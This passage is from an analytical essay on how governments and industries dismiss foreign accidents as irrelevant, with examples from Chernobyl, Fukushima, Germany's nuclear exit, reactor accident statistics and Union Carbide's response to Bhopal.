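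The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube. The ministry that designed the RBMK also owned the Leningrad station, and it withheld the findings of its investigation from the Ministry of Energy, which was about to operate the same reactors at Kursk and Chernobyl. An engineer from Chernobyl who was training at Leningrad went to the control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the station's director had forbidden his staff to share such information with Ministry of Energy employees. Within two days of the accident, before there was a commission to investigate it, the government approved a second pair of RBMKs for Chernobyl, including reactor number four.

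Accounts differ on how much the designers changed afterwards. Yusov and colleagues cite a researcher who describes a serious modernization, with more control rods, new automatic controls for local power and a minimum of 15 rods in the core. The IAEA's advisory group wrote that this accident and a fuel failure at Chernobyl in 1982 had prompted "at most only very limited design modifications". If the 15-rod minimum was a response to the Leningrad accident, Chernobyl's operators were given the rule but not the reason for it, as their director later admitted to the Politburo.

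Another warning came from Chernobyl itself. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, engineers measured the fault in the control rods during start-up tests in December 1983, at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's reactor number four. The chief design organization told every RBMK plant that it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. The IAEA's advisory group concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

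### Would the American accident have helped?

The lessons of Three Mile Island could arguably have prevented Chernobyl, however different the two reactors were. In the foreword to the advisory group's 1992 report, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons. He listed studying operating experience systematically, strengthening technical staff and training at each plant, and designing controls and displays that people can use. All of these were weak at Chernobyl. In Vienna, Soviet experts admitted that their operators had little chance to practice on a simulator, and American officials replied that American operators hadn't either before 1979 (Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*).

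ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by European safety specialists, distinguishes single-loop learning, in which an organization corrects the particular error that caused the trouble, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions the assumptions and policies behind the error. A Soviet engineer who studied the stuck valve at Three Mile Island might reasonably have decided that he could learn little from it about the RBMK. But the failure to pass a warning from Ohio to the operators in Pennsylvania was relevant to him, because his own country had hidden the Leningrad accident from the operators at Chernobyl.

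But the Soviet Union already had better evidence than Three Mile Island could provide. Its engineers had measured the positive void coefficient, seen a tube burst and found the fault in the control rods. A government that ignored all that would probably have ignored a well-translated American report too. It also kept ministries' secrets from each other as a matter of policy, and a foreign accident was unlikely to change that. On this view, disowning Three Mile Island was a result of these habits rather than their cause.

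That objection is strong, but it underrates the first American lesson. A working system for collecting and circulating operating experience would have carried the news from Leningrad and Ignalina to the people at the control desk. Heeding Three Mile Island would probably have given the Soviet Union a better chance of learning from its own earlier incidents, though nobody can say how much better. Instead, it learned from Chernobyl. Frederick Bernthal, an NRC commissioner who had just been to the Soviet Union, said after the accident that the Soviets were "going through much the same thing" that Americans had after 1979 (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*).

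### Japan after two foreign accidents

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission studied the Three Mile Island accident and drew up 52 points for Japanese plants and regulators to act on. In 1987 it concluded that Chernobyl required no immediate change in Japan's rules. The NRC's staff reached the same conclusion about US rules, for much the same reasons, so Japan's decision alone was not a sign of unusual complacency.

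The commission made a more important decision in May 1992. By then regulators in several countries were asking plants to prepare for severe accidents, which go beyond the design basis and damage the core. The commission judged that existing regulation already made such an accident so unlikely that, from an engineering point of view, it need not be expected. It still encouraged the power companies to prepare, but keeping the measure voluntary avoided casting doubt on plants the government had already licensed.

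The companies did prepare, and finished about ten years later. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO installed stronger vents for releasing pressure from the containment, pipes for pumping in water from the fire-fighting system, and cables that let neighboring reactors share electricity. The cables helped save reactor 5 in 2011 by carrying power from a generator at reactor 6 that had survived the flood. Reactors 1 to 3 had no neighbor with power to spare. The companies had planned mainly for failures that start inside a plant, such as a broken pump, and had left out earthquakes and tsunamis that could disable several reactors at once.

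In his foreword to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA's main report on the disaster, director general Yukiya Amano blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". He wrote that operators believed this and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it. In its 1992 decision, for example, the commission used the low probability of a severe accident as a reason not to require defenses against one, although Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were reasons to doubt such probabilities.

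Still, it is hard to argue that studying Chernobyl would have prevented the meltdowns at Fukushima. Nothing in the Soviet accident showed that Fukushima's seawall was too low or that its generators should not be in a basement. But studying Chernobyl might have reduced the harm. Several European countries fitted their reactors with filtered vents in the 1980s and early 1990s, so that operators could release pressure without releasing most of the radioactive particles. The vents at Fukushima had no filters, though filters would have done little about the large share of radioactive material that leaked out by other routes.

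There were better foreign warnings. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant near Bordeaux and disabled some of its safety pumps, and in 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump house at the Madras plant in India. Japan paid attention, so disowning alone does not explain its failure to prepare. The Madras flood was one reason the regulator and the companies began a flooding study, which showed in 2006 what a wave higher than the site would do to Fukushima Daiichi. They accepted that a foreign event was relevant and got the right answer, but did not act on it in time.

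### What disowning does to the accident rate

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered core meltdowns in the three best-known accidents: Three Mile Island 2, Chernobyl 4 and Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. The rate would be higher if it included smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

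Anyone who excludes an accident from the count because the reactor was different should also exclude the years that such reactors ran without melting down. The 17 RBMKs had run for a combined total of about 425 years by March 2011, based on their start-up and closure dates. Treating Fukushima as a Japanese accident means excluding all of Japan's reactors, which removes roughly another 1,500 years. Three Mile Island 2 ran for only a few months, so excluding it makes no visible difference to the total operating years.

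| What remains in the count | Meltdowns | Reactor-years | One meltdown per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | 14,500 | 2,900 years |
| Without RBMKs | 4 | 14,075 | 3,500 years |
| Without RBMKs or Japan | 1 | 12,575 | 12,600 years |
| Without Three Mile Island 2 either | 0 | 12,575 | None observed |

Leaving out Chernobyl barely changes the estimated frequency of meltdowns, and it is the exclusion with the best engineering case. Leaving out Japan makes nuclear power look more than three times as safe, and the case for it is much weaker. Putting Japan in a separate group for bad regulation would be fair if critics of its regulators had done so before 2011. Choosing the group after the accident almost guarantees a flattering result, because countries with equally bad regulators that have been lucky so far stay in the count and add their safe years.

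Disowning accidents affects how we judge a claimed risk more than the table suggests. If the true rate were the familiar one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.145 accidents in 14,500 reactor-years. One flood caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairest to count them as a single accident, which brings the total to three. The chance of three or more is about 0.05 percent, which is good reason to doubt the claimed rate. If we exclude the RBMKs and Japan's reactors, one accident remains in 12,575 reactor-years. The chance of at least one is about 12 percent, so that accident could plausibly be bad luck.

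The industry's figures can reasonably be defended, however. In 1988 the IAEA's advisory group set a target of one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. At the rate for existing plants, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 is about 18 percent, so the record doesn't refute that rate. Reactors have probably also become safer since 1979, in which case an average over the whole period overstates today's risk. But the record fairly comfortably rules out an average rate of one in 100,000 for the reactors that ran.

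Even someone who disowned every accident could not show from experience that the yearly risk is as low as one in 100,000. In the most generous case, all 14,500 reactor-years count and there were no meltdowns. If a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown is *r*, the chance of getting through *N* reactor-years without one is about e^(−*rN*). Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for *r* at the value that would give a clean record a one-in-twenty chance. Setting e^(−*rN*) to 0.05 gives *rN* ≈ 3, so the limit is 3 divided by 14,500, or about one in 4,800. A perfect record would therefore still be compatible with a risk some twenty times higher than one in 100,000. Excluding the disowned reactors' years as well raises the limit to about one in 4,200, because there is less data.

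A clean record would be just as compatible with a risk of one in a million, so that limit is not an estimate of the risk. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 750 years with 400 reactors. Any confidence in such a figure has to come from the calculation, and severe accidents are among the few real tests of it.

The assumed accident rate matters for money as well as for reassurance. By November 2013 the Japanese government had set aside about $80 billion for the Fukushima clean-up, not counting the decommissioning of the reactors, according to Downer's article in The Ecologist. If an $80 billion accident happens once every 100,000 reactor-years, the average cost is $0.8 million a year for each reactor. If it happens once every 4,800 reactor-years, the rate we get by counting Fukushima as one accident, the average is about $17 million.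 American plant owners had an insurance pool of only about $12 billion, and the law protected them from losses beyond that.

Spread over a reactor's output, the average cost of disasters is small. A large reactor produces nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $17 million a year comes to about a fifth of a cent for each, and even the $500 billion clean-up that some critics of the industry predicted would add only 1.3 cents. That doesn't support the economist Mark Cooper's claim, quoted by Downer, that nobody would own a reactor if owners had to bear the full liability. The size of a single loss supports it better, since few companies could survive an $80 billion bill, however rarely it arrives. Either way, a government that bases insurance requirements on the disowned rate will require far too little.

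### Learning from other people's accidents

Studies of other industries suggest that organizations can learn from one another's failures, though not always when they most need to. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin, in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), analyzed the accident costs of the large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with the rate it could be expected to aim for, given its own past and its competitors' performance. Railroads near that rate learned mainly from their own experience, while those well above or below it learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads' operations and accidents.

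If nuclear operators behave like the railroads, those who consider their plant's record normal have little inclination to look abroad. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, blamed complacency for the negligence at Chernobyl, which had the best reliability record of the 15 plants of its type (Los Angeles Times). Chernobyl does not fit the railroad pattern neatly, because an exceptionally good record should have made the staff more curious about other plants. In any case, the staff were allowed to find out very little about the other RBMKs.

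In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined attempts by organizations around the world to launch payloads into orbit. They tested how well each organization's past successes and past failures separately predicted whether its next launch would fail. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained that knowledge longer. They also learned from other organizations' failures. If the same is true of nuclear power, operators learn less from running reactors uneventfully than from accidents, and accidents in other countries become more valuable as lessons. But rockets fail often enough to measure whether an organization has improved, whereas nuclear power has had only three severe accidents, too few for a similar study of meltdowns.

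The nuclear industry has built institutions that make it harder to disown an accident. After Three Mile Island, American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants, shares information among them and promotes training (Heritage Foundation's *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl*). The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which Lord Marshall helped to found after Chernobyl, does similar work on a larger scale and had members on both sides of the Iron Curtain from the start. Members send each other reports of faults and near misses, and their engineers inspect each other's plants. They do this partly out of self-interest, since a meltdown in one country can lead others to close their reactors.

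The inspectors report to the plant's managers in confidence. ESReDA's guide quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on why this might be necessary: accidents do enough harm to make learning from them very important, but "the politics of blame" make it very difficult. A manager who expects his mistakes to be made public will report fewer of them. But the public cannot check whether he has fixed the problems, and WANO has no legal power to make him fix them.

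TEPCO belonged to WANO for more than twenty years before the tsunami. The association mostly examined how members ran their plants, and said much less about whether the plants were in the right place or their seawalls were high enough. After 2011 its members agreed to more frequent inspections and extended them to cover preparations for severe accidents.

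## Why do some countries disown a foreign accident and others not?

Some countries did count a foreign accident against their own reactors. Italy turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, and in 2011 Germany and Switzerland decided to give it up. None of the three had an RBMK reactor or expected a fifteen-meter tsunami, so all of them could have argued that the accidents weren't relevant to their own reactors.

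### Merkel's argument

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, did disown the Fukushima accident at first. She was a physicist by training and had long supported nuclear power. In 2010 her government had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Immediately after the earthquake, she told reporters that Germany faced no threat from earthquakes or waves of that size (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016, *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*). On 13 March 2011 she told the broadcaster ARD (2011) that the country could not carry on as usual, but also that its plants were safe as far as anyone knew. If they weren't, she said, her oath of office would oblige her to switch them off at once.

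The next day she suspended the extension for three months, and the seven oldest reactors soon came off the grid. The decision was awkward because nobody had learned anything new about those reactors since the day before.

Merkel's eventual answer was about the reliability of predictions. On 16 April, she said that forecasts and safety planning had proved inadequate in a highly developed industrial country (Bundesregierung, *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11*, 2011). She gave the full argument to parliament on 9 June (Merkel, 2011, in *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*). She had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that it would never in practice turn into a disaster in a high-technology country with high safety standards, and now it had. She said everyone knew that Germany would not have the same earthquake and tsunami, but the question was whether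 governments could rely on the assumptions and probability calculations behind their decisions.

Merkel thus accepted the relevance defense for the reactors but rejected it for the experts, much as Downer does. Her argument undermines her own earlier position, because she had trusted reactors in a certain kind of country, and a country of that kind had just had three meltdowns. But it doesn't show that German reactors were too dangerous. A year later, the Japanese parliament's commission gave defenders of German reactors a possible reply, that Japan had excellent engineers but a captured regulator. Germany might have had equally good engineers and a better regulator, though someone would have had to show that.

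She also applied the argument to the electricity supply. She told parliament that a national blackout was extremely unlikely, but that Fukushima had shown that extremely unlikely events can happen. The grid regulator would therefore be able to keep one of the closed reactors in reserve for the next two winters. Refusing to accept remote risks does not help in deciding whether to keep a reactor, because keeping it carries a remote risk of an accident and giving it up carries a remote risk of a blackout.

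### The engineers and the ethicists

Merkel's government consulted two commissions, and the engineers on the Reactor Safety Commission gave it little reason to leave nuclear power. The commission, which advises the environment ministry, reviewed all 17 German reactors in two months. According to the ministry's summary, *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, German designers had allowed for floods expected about once in 100,000 years, whereas the design of Fukushima Daiichi was inadequate for a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years. German plants also had an additional outside power supply and more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against external impacts.

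These differences existed, and the Fukushima accident depended on them. It was less clear whether other routes could lead to a meltdown in Germany. The engineers also considered aircraft crashes, explosions and the loss of cooling water, but they had so little time that they postulated many of their criteria instead of deriving them from analysis. They assumed that every plant matched its license and that its owner had made all the safety improvements earlier reviews had called for, an assumption that would have made TEPCO's plant look better too.

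The other body was the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its 17 members included the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a cardinal and a Protestant bishop. The commission wrote in *Germany's energy transition* (2011) that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear energy, but not the risks themselves. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, so people no longer believed that it could not happen in Germany. Weeks later, nobody could say how much damage there would be or where it would end. The accident had also begun with an event the reactors were not designed to withstand. The American Nuclear Society cited this fact to excuse the plant, but the commission wrote that it exposed the limits of technical risk assessments.

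The members disagreed about how to weigh such a risk. Some thought that no benefit could justify a technology capable of a catastrophe without limits in space or time. Others wanted to compare nuclear power with the alternatives, including their risks. They did not settle this, but they agreed that a rational person need not judge a risk by multiplying the damage by its probability. Suppose one technology displaces ten people every year, and another has a one in 10,000 chance each year of displacing 100,000. Both displace ten people a year on average, but a country might reasonably prefer the first because it could always find homes for ten people.

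Both groups could support closing the reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, which they thought would take at most a decade. That conclusion depends at least as much on the alternatives as on Fukushima. The commission accepted that a country with different options might reasonably choose nuclear power.

What replaced the reactors therefore matters. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power and that the added air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The estimate depends on what they assumed would have happened without the phase-out, but it shows that treating a foreign accident as a warning can also cause harm.

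Germany's parliament passed the nuclear exit law on 30 June 2011 by 513 votes to 79. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned (the Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* lists the closures).

### Italy and Switzerland

Italians voted in a referendum on 8 and 9 November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Because this kind of referendum can only repeal existing law, they voted on three legal provisions rather than on whether to close the reactors. The provisions allowed the government to impose sites on unwilling municipalities, granted payments to municipalities that accepted power plants, and let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 percent voted to repeal each one. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy closed its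 last two working plants in 1990.

By 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build reactors again, and its opponents had secured a referendum before the tsunami. After Fukushima the government shelved its plans, and Berlusconi said openly that he hoped to return to them in a year or two, once the public was calmer. The vote went ahead on 12 and 13 June, and about 94 percent voted against the plans, on a turnout of nearly 55 percent. The same ballot included questions on water privatization and on a law that helped ministers avoid appearing in court, which gave many of Berlusconi's opponents other reasons to vote.

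Countries with few or no reactors do not always give up on nuclear power. According to Laka (2012), a Dutch anti-nuclear documentation center, Turkey, Lithuania, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic kept their nuclear ambitions. These countries argued that they did not have earthquakes like Japan's and that new reactors were much safer than a plant from 1971. Turkey does not have magnitude 9 earthquakes, but an earthquake there killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, so the first argument fits Turkey less well.

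Switzerland counted Fukushima against future reactors but not existing ones. On 25 May 2011 its government decided to let the country's five reactors run for as long as they were safe and not to replace them. In *Lessons Learned and Checkpoints based on the Nuclear Accidents at Fukushima*, the Swiss regulator rated their preparations for severe accidents very highly compared to those of other countries, but still saw reason to look for improvements. In November 2016, 54 percent of voters rejected fixed closing dates for the old reactors, and in May 2017, 58 percent approved a law that banned new ones. Keeping the old reactors while banning newer, probably safer ones would be strange if safety were the only consideration, but the old ones supplied nearly 40 percent of Swiss electricity, and no one had yet built their replacements.

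### The election in Baden-Württemberg

The rival explanation is that domestic politics determined the response and Fukushima triggered it. On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Activists had planned it before the earthquake, during a dispute over Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes. Her party, the Christian Democrats, faced a close election in the state on 27 March.

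ARD's interviewer asked Merkel whether she would lose voters if she did not act. She replied that the government did not make policy around every state election. But shortly before the vote, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that, according to the minutes of a meeting, her economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had linked the suspension to the coming elections. Brüderle said the minutes misrepresented him. The Christian Democrats lost the state after almost 58 years in power, and a member of the Green Party became its head of government.

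If Merkel meant the suspension to save the state, it failed, but she still passed the exit law three months later. That doesn't rule out an electoral motive, since losing a conservative stronghold to the Greens gave her a strong reason to take away their best issue. In her memoirs, quoted in *Fukushima* on the environmental website Sonnenseite, she wrote that promoting nuclear power while trying to maintain social peace had been "like squaring the circle".

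The conflict was decades old. By 1975 more than fifty citizens' groups had formed to oppose a reactor planned for Wyhl, a village in the same state, according to openDemocracy. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2011), a German political foundation, observed that thirty years of debate over nuclear power had given the Greens a firm place in the middle-class center of politics. In 2000 a government that included the Greens had agreed with the power companies to limit the lives of the reactors. Merkel's government overturned that policy only a few months before Fukushima, so in 2011 she could return to a modified version of it rather than devise a new exit plan.

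Nuclear power's share of German electricity rose from 31 percent in 1985 to 33 percent in 1990, although fallout from Chernobyl had reached the country in 1986 and the protest movement was already strong. This fits Merkel's argument, because the government could blame a Soviet reactor. It also fits the political explanation, because the Greens had not yet been in national government and there was no large renewable energy industry ready to replace the reactors. Merkel's argument alone doesn't explain Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, the accident that was easiest to blame on someone else.

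### What the comparisons can separate

Countries did not react to Fukushima simply according to how closely their own reactors resembled the ones there. About a third of the reactors in both Germany and the United States were boiling water reactors, the type used at Fukushima (6 of 17 and 35 of 104, according to Global Policy Forum), but only Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

Dependence on nuclear power is not a much better explanation. In 2010, nuclear power supplied about 74 percent of electricity in France, 23 percent in Germany and 20 percent in the United States. France would have found it extremely difficult to give up nuclear power quickly. But the United States kept its reactors despite depending on them slightly less than Germany did, and Switzerland, which depended on nuclear power much more than either, decided not to replace its reactors.

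Hoffman and Durlak compared official documents and politics in France, Germany and the United States. They found that safety reports in all three countries blamed the accident on an extreme natural disaster and recommended modest improvements. Those reports alone should have led all three countries to the same policy. Hoffman and Durlak attribute Germany's different policy to its growing renewable energy industry, protesters who made the most of the country's ties to Japan, and the Ethics Commission's clear message.

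Hoffman and Durlak's evidence on the safety reports is strong, but three countries are too few to separate the causes, since Germany had all three causes and the other countries largely lacked them. The ties to Japan are the least convincing cause, because the United States was Japan's closest ally and General Electric had supplied the design of the reactors. According to a count that Hoffman and Durlak also cite, German papers ran 211 stories on German plants between 28 February and 10 April 2011, while French papers ran 50 on French plants. But Merkel shut down reactors during that period, in the middle of an election campaign, so the change in policy must have caused some of the coverage.

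Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, followed 12 established democracies for two years after the accident, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, legislation and newspaper editorials. They suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has major political allies. They also suggest that such protest is more likely where opponents can draw on existing debate and organizations. They offer these as hypotheses for further research, and 12 countries are too few to support much more.

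The United States fits Hoffman and Durlak's account. In a CBS News poll they cite, support for building more reactors fell from 57 percent in 2008 to 43 percent after Fukushima. But the protests were small, and Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that officials had considered producing less nuclear power.

A country can also learn from an accident without giving up the technology. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) tried to separate Fukushima's effect on national policies from other influences. It observed that safety requirements had generally increased worldwide, but that countries differed widely on whether to keep nuclear power. France strengthened its plants against extreme natural hazards and kept running them. Whether that counts as disowning depends on what French officials then claimed about the remaining risk.

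### Why people accept that foreigners are at fault

Political explanations barely address why the public finds a foreign culprit believable. In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) argued that how much an accident alarms people depends on both its death toll and its "signal value", meaning what it seems to reveal about the future. A train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people think they understand how trains fail. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause much more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it was enormously costly to the nuclear industry.

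Slovic's evidence came from surveys in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how dreadful and how poorly understood they seemed. They also asked how far an accident involving each hazard would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones, which is its signal value. The hazards that people found most dreadful and least familiar tended to have the highest signal value, and nuclear power ranked high on both qualities.

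Disowning an accident lowers its signal value. If people decide that Chernobyl showed what Soviet managers were like, they learn little from it about a reactor in Ohio. When Merkel said that Fukushima showed how unreliable risk calculations were, she raised its signal value for every country that used them. A distant accident can be informative without making people unhappy. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) found that Fukushima increased concern about the environment but had no significant effect on people's well-being in Germany, Switzerland or Britain.

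Research on defensive attribution suggests a motive for blaming the people involved in an accident. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster had students listen to a story about a young man whose parked car rolled down a hill. He did the same thing in every version, but the damage was slight in some and serious in others. The students held him more responsible when the damage was serious. Walster reasoned that a serious accident is less frightening if the victim or the person who caused it did something wrong than if it could happen to anyone.

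Later experiments often failed to find this effect. In 1981 Jerry Burger combined the results of 22 studies and found only a weak overall tendency to blame people more for severe accidents. People blamed the person who caused the accident more as the harm grew if they had little in common with him, but tended to blame him less if they could imagine themselves in his position.

If this carries over to nuclear accidents, the public should readily blame foreign operators who seem very unlike people at home, while engineers should be more inclined to excuse their foreign colleagues. The American Nuclear Society's praise for the Fukushima plant fits that prediction, but the industry's news service later blamed Japanese culture, which doesn't fit. A student judging a motorist is also very different from a country judging a foreign industry, so these experiments are better as a source of ideas than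 as proof.

Researchers have also studied how people explain the failures of other groups. In 1974 Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindu office workers in southern India to imagine someone treating them well or badly, for example a shopkeeper who cheated them. When the person was Hindu, the workers tended to attribute good behavior to character and bad behavior to circumstances. When the person was Muslim, they were less likely to attribute good behavior to character and more likely to blame character for bad behavior.

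The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew named this pattern the ultimate attribution error. Miles Hewstone (1990) reviewed 19 studies of it and found that people tended to attribute another group's failures to lack of ability and its successes to luck, special effort or an easy task, but the effects were uneven and did not appear in every study. Such a tendency would have made it easy for Western audiences to accept a phrase like "a Soviet accident", whether or not it was true.

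### What people told pollsters

Surveys after Chernobyl generally found that support for nuclear power fell. In a cross-national study, Richard Eiser and colleagues (1990) found that the change in attitudes depended partly on issues specific to each country, such as nuclear waste. This suggests that people judged the accident along with disputes they already had at home.

WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies, ran the largest survey after Fukushima, questioning more than 36,000 people between 21 March and 10 April 2011. It estimated that worldwide support for nuclear power fell from 57 percent before the accident to 49 percent after it. In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) used 23,331 of the answers, from 41 countries, to test what might explain the differences between countries.

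Support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Fukushima and in those already building new reactors. The share of electricity that came from nuclear power made no significant difference. Neither did press freedom, although Latré and his colleagues had expected that governments with tight control of the press could limit the change in opinion.

The large number of respondents makes these results look more certain than they are. An earlier study of the same survey found the opposite, that support had fallen more in countries farther from Japan. Latré and his colleagues improved on it by using a statistical model that accounts for how respondents are grouped by country. This matters because each country has only one distance from Fukushima, so the 23,331 respondents provide only 41 observations of distance.

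The pollsters also had no survey from before the accident, and instead asked people afterwards what they had thought before it. People who change their minds sometimes think they always held their new opinion, which would make the change look smaller than it was.

Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that governments simply followed public opinion. Germany made one of the largest policy changes, but it is far from Japan and was not building new reactors, so neither factor predicts an especially large fall in support there.

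### Conditions that favor or hinder disowning

- Disowning is easier when the other country seems technically backward or hostile. Germany kept its reactors after Chernobyl, and Merkel could not describe Japan in those terms. Hewstone's review gives some reason to expect audiences to accept such explanations, but Italian voters in 1987 did not.
- It is harder when opponents are already organized, much of the public agrees with them and a major party takes their side. Germany had all of this in 2011. In the United States support for new reactors fell sharply, but the opposition had no comparable strength.
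- A ready alternative makes it harder. Germany had an earlier exit plan and a growing renewable energy industry, so Merkel could accept that the accident mattered without having to design a new energy policy from scratch.
- It is harder when a government asks people outside the nuclear profession whether the risk is worth taking. The German engineers found their plants better protected than Fukushima, while the Ethics Commission recommended closing them. However, a government may appoint such a commission because it already wants that answer, as supporters of nuclear power alleged in Germany.
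- Direct votes limit what officials can do. Berlusconi hoped to wait until Italians had calmed down, and the referendum prevented it. Swiss voters used theirs to reject a faster exit as well as to ban new reactors.
- Heavy dependence on the technology probably favors disowning, because a quick exit costs more. France is the clearest example, but Switzerland is an exception, and Latré and his colleagues found no sign that dependence protected public support.

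## Does this happen outside nuclear power?

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that people who disown one can wait decades to find out whether they were right. The chemical and aviation industries have provided faster tests. In March 1985 the American company Union Carbide said that the disaster at its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, could not happen at its sister plant in West Virginia. That became much harder to believe less than five months later, when a toxic cloud from the West Virginia plant sent 134 people to hospital emergency rooms. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in Indonesia, and a little over four months later another crashed in Ethiopia. The second crash made it harder to blame the Indonesian airline, because the same model had now failed with a different airline.

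### "It can't happen here"

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, gas spread over the city of Bhopal. About a tonne of water had got into a tank holding some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, and the reaction between them overheated the tank. Early counts exceeded 2,000 deaths. JPT's *Bhopal*, an article in an oil industry magazine by a former Union Carbide employee, gives estimates of up to 8,000.

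Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the Indian company that ran the Bhopal plant. Union Carbide's own factory at Institute, West Virginia, was the model for Bhopal and the only one in the United States that made MIC. After the disaster, the company stopped making MIC at Institute and sent a team to India. When the team reported in March 1985, Jackson Browning, the vice president for health and safety, told the press, "We can confidently say: it can't happen here." In *The Crime of Union Carbide 04*, an article on a campaign site for the survivors, Jayaprakash quotes Browning's reasons at length and compares them with conditions at Bhopal.

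| | Institute, according to Browning | Bhopal, according to Jayaprakash |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of stored MIC | Always below 5°C | About 15 to 40°C |
| High-temperature alarm | Would alert operators within an hour | Set at 11°C, so useless for most of the year |
| Scrubber, which neutralizes MIC | Could take 60,000 pounds an hour | Could take 21,000 pounds an hour |
| Flare, which burns escaping gas | Ready for use | Out of service for a month |

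Jayaprakash set out to accuse the company of double standards, but the company itself admitted much of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, its officials conceded that the refrigeration, the alarm and the flare at Bhopal had not been working. The refrigeration had been off for five months.

This relevance defense does well on the first two parts of the three-part test. The differences existed, and the disaster probably depended on them. In *Impressions of Bhopal*, a chemical engineer's review of the evidence, Macleod (2014) concludes that working safety systems could have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. But most of these differences were in how people ran the plant. An RBMK has a positive void coefficient however well people run it, but a refrigeration unit protects a plant only while it is switched on,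 and Bhopal's managers had shut theirs down.

Federal inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited all five American plants that made or used MIC. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms Linked to Methyl Isocyanate Fined* reported that they called the odds of a similar disaster in the United States "extremely remote" and found that Institute met federal standards. But at Woodbine, Georgia, where Union Carbide used MIC, they found valves that could have kept a leak from reaching the scrubber if closed by accident, and they fined the company $1,280. At another firm's plant in New York State, 40 gallons of MIC had spilled a month before Bhopal, exposing 11 students and teachers at a nearby school to irritating fumes.

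In September 1984, three months before the Bhopal disaster, an internal Union Carbide safety assessment described "a real potential" for a catastrophic leak at Institute if water got into the MIC tanks and set off a runaway reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat, Downplays Report Warning* reports that a congressman made the assessment public in early 1985. Browning replied that a simple change in procedures had removed the risk. He said there had been no reason to send the report to Bhopal, because the water at Institute could have come from a cooling system that Bhopal didn't use.

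So the company had applied the relevance defense in the other direction too. Its engineers had worked out that water in an MIC tank could cause a catastrophe. It didn't tell the managers in India because the water there would have had to come from a different source, which is what later happened.

### The sabotage theory

At the March press conference the company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that the water "could have been a deliberate action", though he declined to call it sabotage. By the end of the year he was telling employees that a deliberate act was the only plausible explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. At the time, a judge in New York was about to hear arguments on whether the victims' lawsuits belonged in American or Indian courts.

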